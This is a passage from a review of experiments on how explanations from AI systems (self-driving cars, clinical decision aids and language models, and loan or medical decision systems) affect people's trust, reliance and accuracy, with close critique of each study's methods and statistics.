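In *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested whether a car should explain itself before or after it acts. Thirty-two people each took four rides in a simulated car that did all the driving. On one ride the car gave no explanations. On another it explained each unexpected action seven seconds beforehand, and on another within a second afterwards. On the remaining ride it explained beforehand and asked for permission to act.

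People compared four rides in a self-driving car. The car explained its actions beforehand on one ride, explained them afterwards on another, asked for permission to act on a third, and gave no explanations on the fourth. People trusted it most when it explained beforehand. However, the average trust rating for the two rides with explanations was not significantly higher than for the ride without them. Asking for permission did not raise trust ratings either, and people thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the one that explained its plans. But when they ranked the four rides by trust, they put asking for permission about level with explaining beforehand.

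Du and colleagues also attribute disagreements between earlier experiments to timing. In studies from 2015 to 2017, cars that gave their reasons before acting gained trust or acceptance. In a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, the car asked the driver to take over and explained why only afterwards. People felt they understood the system better but did not trust it significantly more.

The result is less certain because each ride had different events. On the "before" ride the car met an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while on the "after" ride it had to change lanes for a truck that had stopped abruptly. Some of the difference in trust may come from these events rather than from the timing.

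Seven seconds is also a long time on the road, where a car going 30 miles per hour travels about 94 metres in that time. The car can give seven seconds' notice of a new route or a traffic jam, but not of a jaywalker. When something sudden happens, it can either say a few words as it reacts or explain afterwards.

The effect of an early explanation on anxiety may depend on who is driving. In a 2016 experiment by Koo's team, as Du and colleagues describe it, drivers were less anxious when they were told beforehand why the car was about to act. Du's participants, who did not have to drive, were no less anxious with explanations than without. Du and colleagues suggest that when a car brakes suddenly, a person who is driving notices that this conflicts with their own driving, and worries if they get no explanation.

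Newer studies examine whether passengers need an explanation at all. In an on-road experiment, Kim and colleagues compared a display that was always on with one that appeared only in risky traffic. They concluded that the level of risk could determine when to show an explanation, particularly when passengers felt overwhelmed by information.

*TimelyTale* studied when passengers on real roads wanted explanations and what they wanted to know, with a human driver playing the part of the automation. The researchers then trained a model to predict these moments and found that the most informative data were the car's motion and the passenger's physiological signals. This suggests that passengers often want an explanation because of something they have felt, such as a jolt, so a system that monitored only the traffic would miss some of these moments.

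*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared a car that spoke at every event with a more selective one. The selective car spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, according to rules the researchers had fixed in advance. Forty-one people rode as passengers in virtual reality while they watched the road, used a phone on and off, or watched a video. In the table, the arrows run from the talkative car's result to the selective car's, and all ratings are out of 7.

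| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective car | Felt interrupted | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.7 → 1.5 | 4.7 → 2.4 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.9 → 1.6 | 3.9 → 2.5 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone on and off | Spoke at once | 1.9 → 2.5 | 5.9 → 5.9 |
| Later arrival time | Phone on and off | Waited | 4.0 → 2.6 | 4.0 → 4.2 |
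| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Waited | 4.3 → 2.5 | 5.1 → 4.8 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.4 → 2.2 | 3.6 → 2.4 |

Passengers felt less interrupted by a delayed message, thought its timing more appropriate and found it about as useful. They also felt less interrupted when they got no message, but rated this less useful in all three cases. That result is partly built into the question, because a message that never arrives can hardly be useful. Average trust was 5.0 with both cars.

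For the emergency vehicle, both cars gave the same message at the same moment, yet people found it slightly more of an interruption from the selective car. So they were not judging each message entirely by itself. Perhaps speech stands out more in a car that talks less.

The more passengers had trusted self-driving cars beforehand, the more appropriate they found the selective car compared with the talkative one (a correlation of 0.79). One passenger wanted the car to mention an emergency vehicle because this "confirms that the car noticed the event too". A car that speaks less therefore suits people who already trust it but deprives others of reassurance.

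Staying silent about a visible pedestrian also makes sense only if the passenger can see. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision participants said they trust drivers and strangers every day, which made a driverless car seem less strange to some of them. But their trust had limits, and timely explanations were important for keeping it. Hamid's experiment offers little guidance for these riders because all its passengers were aged 30 or under and watched the road through a headset.

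### Whether the driving situation changes what works

Kaufman complains that most research on self-driving cars treats all people and situations as the same. Two of the experiments described above varied the situation, but neither produced a simple rule for when explanations help.

In the experiment on wrong explanations, people rated how dangerous and how difficult each scene was. They were less willing to rely on the car in dangerous scenes but more willing in difficult ones, perhaps because they doubted that they could do better themselves. When the car described its action correctly but gave a wrong reason for it, people's comfort surprisingly fell less in dangerous scenes than in safe ones, though it fell more in difficult scenes than in easy ones.

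This result is hard to explain by saying that people in dangerous scenes were already uncomfortable and had little comfort left to lose. If that were the reason, the same thing should have happened when both the action and the reason were wrong, because comfort was even lower then, but it did not. The result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a car around it. It is also separate from the finding about false statements that implied a crash, which concerned what the car claimed to be doing, however dangerous the scene was.

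Jin and colleagues compared explanations given while the car followed another vehicle, changed lanes or braked in an emergency. People were more satisfied with the car's messages during lane changes and emergency braking than when the car was following another vehicle. Emotional explanations did better than rational ones, and both did better than a status message, but the size of these advantages did not differ significantly between manoeuvres.

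This is weak evidence that one style suits every situation. People rated emergency braking as no riskier than following another vehicle, so the videos apparently failed to convey the danger that was supposed to affect the results. The analysis also treated three ratings from the same person as if they came from three people. Because each person saw all three styles but only one manoeuvre, this could exaggerate the differences between manoeuvres and hide whether the effect of a style depends on the manoeuvre.

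The experiments also differ from rides in the automated cars available today. Driverless taxis already operate in several American cities, and Hamid and colleagues cite an analysis of one service's 7.14 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Kaufman and colleagues note that Tesla and Waymo vehicles already have interfaces that explain the car's behaviour. But in these experiments researchers wrote or designed the explanations, and most participants encountered them in a simulator, a headset or an online video. Few participants had ridden in an automated car before, and none rode for long enough to get used to one, so a message that reassured them might irritate someone who rides often.

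According to *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), most methods for explaining self-driving cars still serve developers rather than passengers. A developer can spend an afternoon studying a recording of a sudden stop, but a passenger needs a short explanation before the car moves off again.

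## When do explanations help clinicians and patients?

Clinicians usually have more time than a car's passengers to study an explanation, and they can reject the advice that comes with it. They remain responsible for the decision, so an explanation should be most useful if it helps them tell right advice from wrong.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of AI explanations in medical imaging in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*. Explanations raised trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved decisions in 23 of 34.

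### Explained advice and no advice

These totals do not show how much the explanations contributed. If doctors do better with explained AI advice than with no AI, the advice alone could account for the whole gain. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers have to compare explained advice with the same advice unexplained. Ud Din and colleagues accepted studies that made either comparison, and their totals combine the two. They class only 12 of the 51 studies as controlled experiments, and 20 had no formal comparison. The number that isolated the effect of the explanation is therefore probably small.

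In a 2024 experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues cite the whole rise as a positive effect on decisions, but the heatmap added less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Of the changes that neurosurgeons made because of the heatmap, 31% were wrong. In a 2023 experiment with 16 orthopaedists, adding heatmaps to the AI's predictions did not improve accuracy either.

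Results from working clinics conflict. In 2020, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps while they read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses. In 2025, AI with explanations significantly improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres. As the review describes them, neither study separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's advice.

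Many of the studies are also weak. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias, and they automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians.

### The same advice with and without reasons

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, compared decision support with and without explanations, which most studies do not do. They gave 32 anaesthesia and intensive care physicians in Vienna the records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw an estimate from a clinical decision support system, and could then revise their own.

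The physicians believed that two AI systems were advising them. In fact both gave the same estimates, but one added a chart of the factors that had supposedly mattered most, which is a feature-based explanation. The researchers decided at random which system advised on which patient. They then measured how far the advice moved people:

**weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)**

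A physician who starts at 40%, receives advice of 70% and settles on 50% has moved a third of the way toward the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 0.33. The weight is 0 if the physician ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

Physicians gave the advice a median weight of 0.35 without the explanation and 0.31 with it, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.115). They ignored the advice in 30% of cases and otherwise typically moved about halfway towards it. Months later, the team asked them how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median rating of 7 out of 10 to the system with explanations and 4 to the one without. The explanation appears to have raised physicians' trust in the system without changing how much they relied on its advice.

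A genuine explanation might have had more influence. Laxar and colleagues generated the chart's values at random and included fictional factors, and some physicians questioned it. Participants were therefore right to give the advice no extra weight. The trust scores are more troubling, because a chart of random numbers seems to have made a system look much more trustworthy. The experiment also measured only how far people changed their estimates, not whether their final estimates were more accurate.

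### More detail, more strain?

Explanations take effort to read, which could matter to a radiologist with a long list of scans. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten images alone and then ten in each of four further rounds. The AI, which was right about 81% of the time, gave more information in each round:

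1. its diagnosis
2. the probability of each possible diagnosis
3. the probabilities and the suspected location of the tumour
4. the same, with areas of high and low confidence marked

The extra detail made no significant difference to how mentally demanding people found the task. Stress was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale in the third round than in the first (*p* = 0.015), but not significantly higher in the second or fourth. This is only weak evidence that showing the tumour's location is stressful. The result would not be significant after a strict correction for the team's six comparisons, and tiredness or practice could have affected it because everyone did the rounds in the same order.

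Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence scores caused over-reliance and lowered accuracy, but their figures probably contain a mistake. Compared with the round that showed no scores, accuracy was 1.5 points lower when the AI was at least 90% confident and 8.7 points lower when it was less confident. The paper gives *p* = 0.020 for the small difference and *p* = 0.675 for the large one. Both values could be correct only if the team had measured the small difference about thirty times as precisely as the large one, but it measured trust, agreement and time about equally precisely in both cases.

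Swapping the two *p* values removes the anomaly. If that correction is right, accuracy fell when the AI was unsure, most likely because those images were harder. Clinicians also trusted the AI less on those images, agreed with it less and took longer, which is how people should respond to a useful confidence score.

In a 2025 companion paper, also with 28 clinicians, Ud Din and colleagues reported that more detailed explanations lowered accuracy compared with the diagnosis alone. They also reported that the extra detail made the advice harder to understand and had no effect on trust. If the rounds again came in a fixed order, tiredness could explain part of this result too.

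### Following advice while trusting it less

Stated trust can also fall while agreement rises. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 US clinicians who treat patients remotely to diagnose strep throat from a list of symptoms and a smartphone photo. For the first four patients, the clinicians had the Modified Centor Score, a standard checklist that uses age and symptoms to estimate the probability of strep. For the next four, they had a mock-up of an AI system with one of three kinds of supporting information: figures on its general accuracy, a chart of feature contributions, or photos of other patients.

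| | Checklist | AI with accuracy figures | AI with feature contributions | AI with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Recognised strep when present | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Ruled out strep when absent | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Wanted a test for patients without strep | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

Clinicians agreed with the AI far more often than with the checklist. But when the AI came with accuracy figures or feature contributions, they reported significantly less trust in it than in the checklist, and they wanted a confirmatory test for more of the patients who did not have strep. Gomez and colleagues point out that professional bodies endorse the checklist and clinicians know it well, which could explain why they trusted the checklist more.

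The difference in agreement is less impressive than it looks. For patients who had strep, the checklist gave a probability of only 11% to 17%, yet the researchers counted clinicians as agreeing with it only if they diagnosed strep. A clinician who reads "11%" and concludes that the patient probably doesn't have strep is agreeing with the checklist. The scoring may account for much of the low agreement and some of the apparent gain in accuracy.

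The experiment also cannot show what the explanations added, because nobody saw the AI's advice without any supporting information. It cannot detect over-reliance either, because the AI was right about every patient.

The comparison between the three kinds of information is fairer, because the researchers assigned them at random. Clinicians who saw examples agreed with the AI more often than those who saw feature contributions, and were better at ruling out strep. Their trust did not differ significantly. But each clinician saw only two patients with strep and two without, so a few unusual photos could have had a large effect on the results.

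### Marked regions or a typical case?

In an experiment on chest X-rays published in 2024, marked features did better than examples as explanations. The experiment compared a local explanation, which gives the reason for one prediction, with a global explanation, which describes how the system works in general. The local explanation was a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The global one was in practice an example-based explanation, since it showed a typical X-ray of the proposed disease with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it.

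The researchers recruited 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six and wrong about two.

| | Marked region | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | 93% | 85% |
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 24% | 26% |
| Average time on the advice when the AI was right | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

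The difference was significant when the advice was correct, but not when it was wrong. If the AI is right three times in four, these rates give an overall accuracy of 75.5% with marked regions and 70.5% with typical X-rays. Even if the small difference with wrong advice is real, marked regions would give higher accuracy with any AI that was right more than a quarter of the time.

That advantage came from physicians accepting good advice rather than catching errors. Physicians who saw a marked region agreed with the AI more quickly whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers describe as reliance without verification. The choice between the two styles had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they felt in their diagnoses.

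Unexpectedly, when the AI's advice was right, radiologists did better with marked regions than with typical X-rays only if the AI reported low confidence, while the other physicians did so only if it reported high confidence. The researchers suggest that high-confidence advice with a precise box particularly sways non-specialists, while specialists are particularly sceptical of low-confidence advice accompanied only by a typical X-ray.

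This experiment also didn't test advice without an explanation. Gaube and colleagues (2023) did, and found that physicians who were not X-ray specialists made better decisions when correct advice came with marked regions on the X-ray than when it came without an explanation.

The strep and X-ray results do not necessarily contradict each other. The clinicians judging strep could compare two photos that matched the AI's diagnosis with two from patients with the opposite diagnosis. The physicians reading X-rays saw only one image, which illustrated the diagnosis the AI had proposed. Miller's emphasis on contrast implies that the four photos should help more, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

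Some small studies suggest that the content of an explanation matters more than whether there is one. Ud Din and colleagues describe three such studies on prostate scans. In two of them, from 2022 and 2024, ten radiologists got no benefit from heatmaps and similar explanations, and those in the 2024 study complained that the marks were in the wrong places. In the third, from 2023, seven radiologists worked with explanations based on medical concepts, and their understanding, trust and scoring accuracy improved. Doctors can check a statement about a lesion's features against what they know, but with a coloured patch they have to guess what the model detected.

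### When the advice is wrong

Wrong AI advice can mislead clinicians even when it comes without an explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

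An explanation could in principle protect clinicians from such errors. If a heatmap marks part of an image that has nothing to do with the proposed diagnosis, the clinician has a reason to distrust the advice. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from biased models, which repeatedly make the same kind of mistake.

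The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

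With a standard model and image-based explanations, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than without AI. With a biased model they were 11.3 points less accurate, and the explanations did not prevent the drop, which was about two and a half times as large as the gain. The 4.4-point gain is again relative to no advice, so it does not show what the explanations added. The result for the biased model is more informative because the researchers could compare clinicians who saw explanations with those who did not.

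A 2023 study of mammograms, described by Ud Din and colleagues, had a similar result. Its 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical information reduced their over-reliance on wrong suggestions. A possible reason is that physicians don't use explanations to investigate suspicious advice. In a 2024 eye-tracking study, they looked at the explanation no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

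In the scouting-robot experiments by Wang and colleagues, explanations helped people catch errors, probably because the explanations showed when the robot was likely to be wrong. A heatmap doesn't show this if the model bases a wrong answer on the right part of the image.

Only six of the 51 studies in the imaging review explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used advice designed to make doctors think before accepting it. In the 2024 study, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a marked image, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the 2025 study, ten readers saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust matched the AI's performance more closely. These results are promising, but they come from a total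 of 26 readers.

### Language models that explain a diagnosis

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which offer a doctor more to check than a heatmap does but may also be more persuasive. Most trials have tested only whether access to a model helps. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial. In a 2025 trial on managing patients, physicians scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. The paper also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained errors.

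*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting an AI diagnosis. In the study, 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table show how often radiologists followed GPT-4's first choice, depending on whether its explanation was right.

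| | Diagnosis alone | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first choice was right | 15 of 20 cases | 13 of 20 cases | 16 of 20 cases |
| Radiologists' gain in accuracy over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone (*p* = 0.040). Part of this difference probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more answer right when asked to reason step by step.

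The team's further checks gave mixed results for the advantage over the diagnosis alone. It remained significant when they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, but not when they adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds (*p* = 0.081). It disappeared among the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three versions or wrong in all three. This last check left out the cases where the advice differed most between versions, so it may have missed a real effect.

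Spitzer and colleagues argue that reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as without it, so it seems to have helped mainly by getting them to accept more of the right diagnoses. The 30% figure is also based on only four cases.

The list's poor result is surprising, since doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. An explanation that resembles good clinical practice can therefore still increase over-reliance.

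When an AI system cites its sources, a doctor can read them to check its answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

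The physicians' judgments of the sources were closely related to whether they changed their minds:

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Relying on the sources was reasonable. The AI's answer was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated the question thought a source supported it, compared with 66% otherwise. But relying on the sources also led physicians to give up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one.

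The experiment does not prove that the citations caused this. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, and a physician who already found the AI's answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously. There was also no comparison group that saw the answers without sources. The finding about wrong advice rests on only 48 decisions. A more accurate model would give wrong advice less often, but would not necessarily make physicians better at recognising it.

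Dermatologists do not always defer to AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) gave 223 dermatologists AI advice on whether skin lesions were malignant. The dermatologists adopted the AI's answer only 10% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 86% of the time when the reverse was true. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point. Among the physicians Chanda's team studied, the corresponding rates were 64% and 65%.

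The tasks were different, so the contrast does not show that citations made the physicians more willing to change their minds. But it shows why a persuasive explanation could have opposite effects within medicine. It might help the dermatologists in Küper's experiment, who rejected most of the good advice they needed, but would probably harm the radiologists in Dratsch's, who already accepted too much bad advice.

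Experience also mattered in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, where a language model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased responses from the model greatly reduced the benefit, and adding its step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. Jabbour's team likewise found that explanations do not undo the harm from a biased model.

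Most of these experiments used written cases and gave physicians all the information before the AI's advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a model that made suggestions while the physician was still talking to the patient. Explanations could have a different effect there, because a plausible explanation for one diagnosis might influence which questions the physician asks next.

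### Explanations for patients

A radiologist can compare the AI's reasons with the scan, but most patients cannot. Patients are more likely to want to know what a result means and what to do about it. A reassuring explanation of a wrong answer could lead someone to delay treatment. This risk is greatest with symptom checkers, apps that suggest possible causes of the symptoms a user enters, because users may act on the advice before any clinician sees it.

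The most rigorous experiment in the review by Ud Din and colleagues is better evidence about patients than about clinicians. In this 2022 study, 118 people saw one of three explanations of an AI's output on medical images. One was a counterfactual, an altered version of the image that would have changed the AI's answer, and the other two were heatmaps. People who saw counterfactuals understood the AI better, trusted it more and were more satisfied than those who saw heatmaps.

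The review treats this as the strongest evidence for example-based explanations, which it takes to include counterfactuals. But the participants were not medical experts. A heatmap may not help someone much if they don't know what healthy tissue looks like, while a counterfactual gives them an image to compare with the original. Clinicians already know what healthy tissue looks like, so the advantage may be smaller for them. All three groups saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether counterfactuals are better for lay people than no explanation.

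Language models can also put a specialist's report into plain words. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Explaining Radiology Reports* (Bozer and Pekçevik, 2025) tested how well free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot explain 100 radiology reports. Expert reviewers rated the explanations for medical correctness and how easy they were to understand.

Experts are best placed to judge whether an explanation is correct, because a patient might not notice that it describes a harmless cyst as a tumour. Experts are less able to judge what patients will understand. People can also misjudge their own understanding. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood an AI's output. A better test of understanding would ask patients to say what their report means and what they would do next, and compare their answers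 with a doctor's.

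## Do people prefer different explanations for different kinds of decision?

The experiments on robots, cars and medicine used different explanations, participants and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Ahn and colleagues partly avoided this problem by writing the same six styles of explanation for several kinds of decision and asking the same questions about each. People's preferences varied from one decision to another, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the variation came from the setting.

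### Six explanations of a refused loan

The team recruited US adults online between January and April 2022 and analysed the answers of 698. Each person read one randomly assigned scenario in which an AI system had refused them a loan, predicted that they would arrive late for a meeting, given them a good or bad medical result, or recommended films they would like or dislike. Everyone then read six explanations for what the AI had done.

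The table gives the explanations for the refused loan in shortened form. The applicant has a good credit history but no job.

| Style | What it told the applicant |
|---|---|
| Complete | You have always repaid on time, your credit score is 750, and you have $10,000 of credit and $20,000 in your account. But you have no job or income, and you are a single woman paying rent. |
| Contrastive, with another person | You have no job or income. An approved customer had a job and earned $32,500 more. |
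| Contrastive, over time | When you got a loan two years ago, you had a job paying over $40,000. Now you have no job or income. |
| Counterfactual | With a job paying over $40,000, you could have had the loan. |
| Example-based, detailed | The most similar refused customer also repaid on time, had a credit score of 600 and similar finances, and had no job or income. You are both single women in your mid-forties. |
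| Example-based, brief | The most similar refused customer had a credit score 150 points below yours and $1,000 more credit, and was single. |

These explanations differ in content as well as style. The brief example is the only one that never mentions the missing job. It mostly lists differences between two refused applicants, which cannot explain why the bank refused both. The complete explanation includes being a single woman among the reasons for the refusal, which reads like an admission of discrimination.

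### Which explanations people ranked highest

Participants ranked the six explanations by overall preference and by how detailed, understandable, useful and trustworthy they found them. Across all scenarios, the complete explanation came first on all five rankings and the brief example came last. Miller's account of human explanation would have predicted higher rankings for the short, contrastive styles.

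The order changed in three of the six scenarios:

| Scenario | What the AI system reported | Styles that matched or beat the complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused loan | The bank has turned you down | Counterfactual and comparison with another person both beat it |
| Late arrival | You will arrive 20 minutes later than usual | Comparison with your usual journey matched it |
| Bad medical result | You are at risk of a serious heart condition | Comparison with another person matched it |
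| Good medical result | Your dizziness and chest pain were temporary | None reported |
| Good film recommendations | Here are films in your favourite genre | None reported |
| Bad film recommendations | Here are films in a genre you don't favour | None reported |

For the late arrival, the comparison was between heavy overnight snow and the usual journey, with no snow and good traffic. A driver who knows the route probably needs no more explanation than that. Someone refused a loan has more use for a target to meet, which the counterfactual gives directly and the comparison with an approved customer implies.

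Ahn and colleagues describe these differences from a chart. They do not give average ranks or test whether the styles differed significantly within each scenario. With about 116 people per scenario, a style that appears to match the complete explanation could be somewhat better or worse.

The paper's discussion also contradicts its results. According to the discussion, contrastive explanations were less effective in time-sensitive situations and when comparing outcomes such as winning and losing. But the late arrival was one of the most time-sensitive scenarios, and a contrastive explanation tied for first there. The loan was the clearest case of winning or losing, and comparison with another person was among the most popular styles. The results section is more reliable because it describes the rankings themselves.

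### Why people chose them

People thought it was harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation than in most of the other explanations, but they also thought it improved their understanding of the decision the most. They seem to have accepted some extra reading to get a fuller account.

In written comments, 135 people justified their rankings by pointing to particular facts in the explanations. Those who read about the loan often mentioned employment or income, and one wrote that "income matters". People made such comments less often about the medical results, perhaps because they had less idea which facts should count. This suggests that the success of a short explanation depends partly on whether the writer selects the reason people already expect.

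Of another 77 people who commented on the comparisons, 13 disliked all comparisons, 14 disliked being compared with other people, and 17 liked being compared with someone similar or typical. So a style that comes first on average can still annoy many of the people who receive it. Some participants also objected to the use of personal details such as age and marital status, which they thought irrelevant or a sign of profiling.

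### What the path analysis adds

Ahn and colleagues also used path analysis, which estimates several relationships at once, to examine what might explain the rankings. A scenario might affect a ranking directly or indirectly, for example by making the information seem harder, which then changes which explanation people prefer. For each style, the team estimated how strongly such factors were linked to whether a person ranked that style first or second.

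Most links between scenarios and rankings were weak, as measured by a standardised coefficient where 0 means no link and values near 1 or −1 mean a very strong one. People who got bad film recommendations were more likely to favour the comparison over time (0.12), and people who got the good medical result were less likely to find that comparison detailed enough (−0.11). Taken alone, a link of 0.12 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in a ranking.

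Indirect effects were weaker still, because each is calculated by multiplying the links that make it up. The good medical result was linked to the difficulty of the information at 0.18, and difficulty was linked to preferring the counterfactual at 0.06, so the indirect effect was about 0.01, which is too small to matter to a designer. Its direction is also unclear, because the paper treats a higher score on the difficulty question as easier in one place and harder in another.

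The strongest links, roughly 0.2 to 0.5, were between how much an explanation improved people's understanding and how highly they ranked it. But the team measured improved understanding by asking how each explanation "enhance[d] your understanding of why you were given the decision", and one of the five rankings was about almost the same thing. A link between two such similar questions reveals little about why people prefer an explanation.

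### The setting or the bad news?

The loan scenario differs from the others in outcome as well as setting, and Ahn and colleagues did not include an approved loan. In an earlier study, *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) did. They asked 216 people about online adverts and refused loans, then another 960 about a laptop loan or a mortgage that a lender had either approved or refused.

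Each question showed two explanations and asked which one a fictional customer would prefer. One was always a counterfactual. The other was a feature-based explanation, which listed either only the factors that had counted towards the decision or also those that had counted against it. The study's estimates make it possible to calculate how often an average respondent would choose the counterfactual, if the two explanations were otherwise alike:

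| Decision | Counterfactual chosen over factors for the decision | Counterfactual chosen over factors for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Advert shown | 23% | 47% |
| Laptop loan approved | 28% | 14% |
| Mortgage approved | 20% | 17% |
| Laptop loan refused | 45% | 43% |
| Mortgage refused | 51% | 51% |

Counterfactuals were unpopular when a loan was approved but did about as well as the lists when it was refused. Both cases involved lending, so the outcome must have made the difference. Few people who have just got a mortgage want to know what would have led to a refusal. Counterfactuals therefore probably did well in Ahn's loan scenario more because the application was refused than because it was for a loan.

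Ahn's medical scenarios fit this account. Explanations based on comparison with another person matched the complete explanation when the result was bad, but the team reported no such match when the result was good.

The amount of money at stake seems to have mattered less, since the figures for laptops and mortgages are similar. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) also found no significant difference between a routine purchase and a high-stakes one in how explanations affected people's choices.

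Ramon and colleagues did find one difference between adverts and loans, in how specific people wanted the reasons to be. For an advert, people preferred a general reason, such as visits to sports websites, to the name of a particular site. Whether a loan was approved or refused, and whether it was for a laptop or a house, they preferred specific reasons. An estimated 59% would choose the general version for an advert, and 66% to 79% would choose the specific version for a loan.

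Ramon and colleagues had predicted this because someone who sees an advert has usually not decided to buy anything, while a loan applicant has already committed to applying. The researchers acknowledge that adverts and loans differ in many other ways. For example, an explanation that names a website may remind people that an advertiser is tracking them.

### Do people want more detail?

Ramon's respondents generally preferred explanations with six factors to those with three, except for the refused laptop loan, where the two lengths were about equally popular. The general preference is consistent with Ahn's experiment, in which complete explanations were successful.

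*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) found that people preferred a longer explanation for bad news, although the earlier finding could suggest they want a shorter one. The study tested "even if" explanations, which tell people what could have been different without changing the outcome. For example, a refused applicant might learn that the bank would have said no even if they had asked for less money. People compared a basic version with a longer one that also named a second, hidden factor behind the result. They found the longer version more useful 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% for refused ones.

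Both versions were short, and neither came close to listing every factor. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that Ahn's complete explanation lost its lead in the loan scenario because of length alone. Its apparent admission of discrimination may have put people off, or they may have wanted to know what they could change.

### The setting or the wording?

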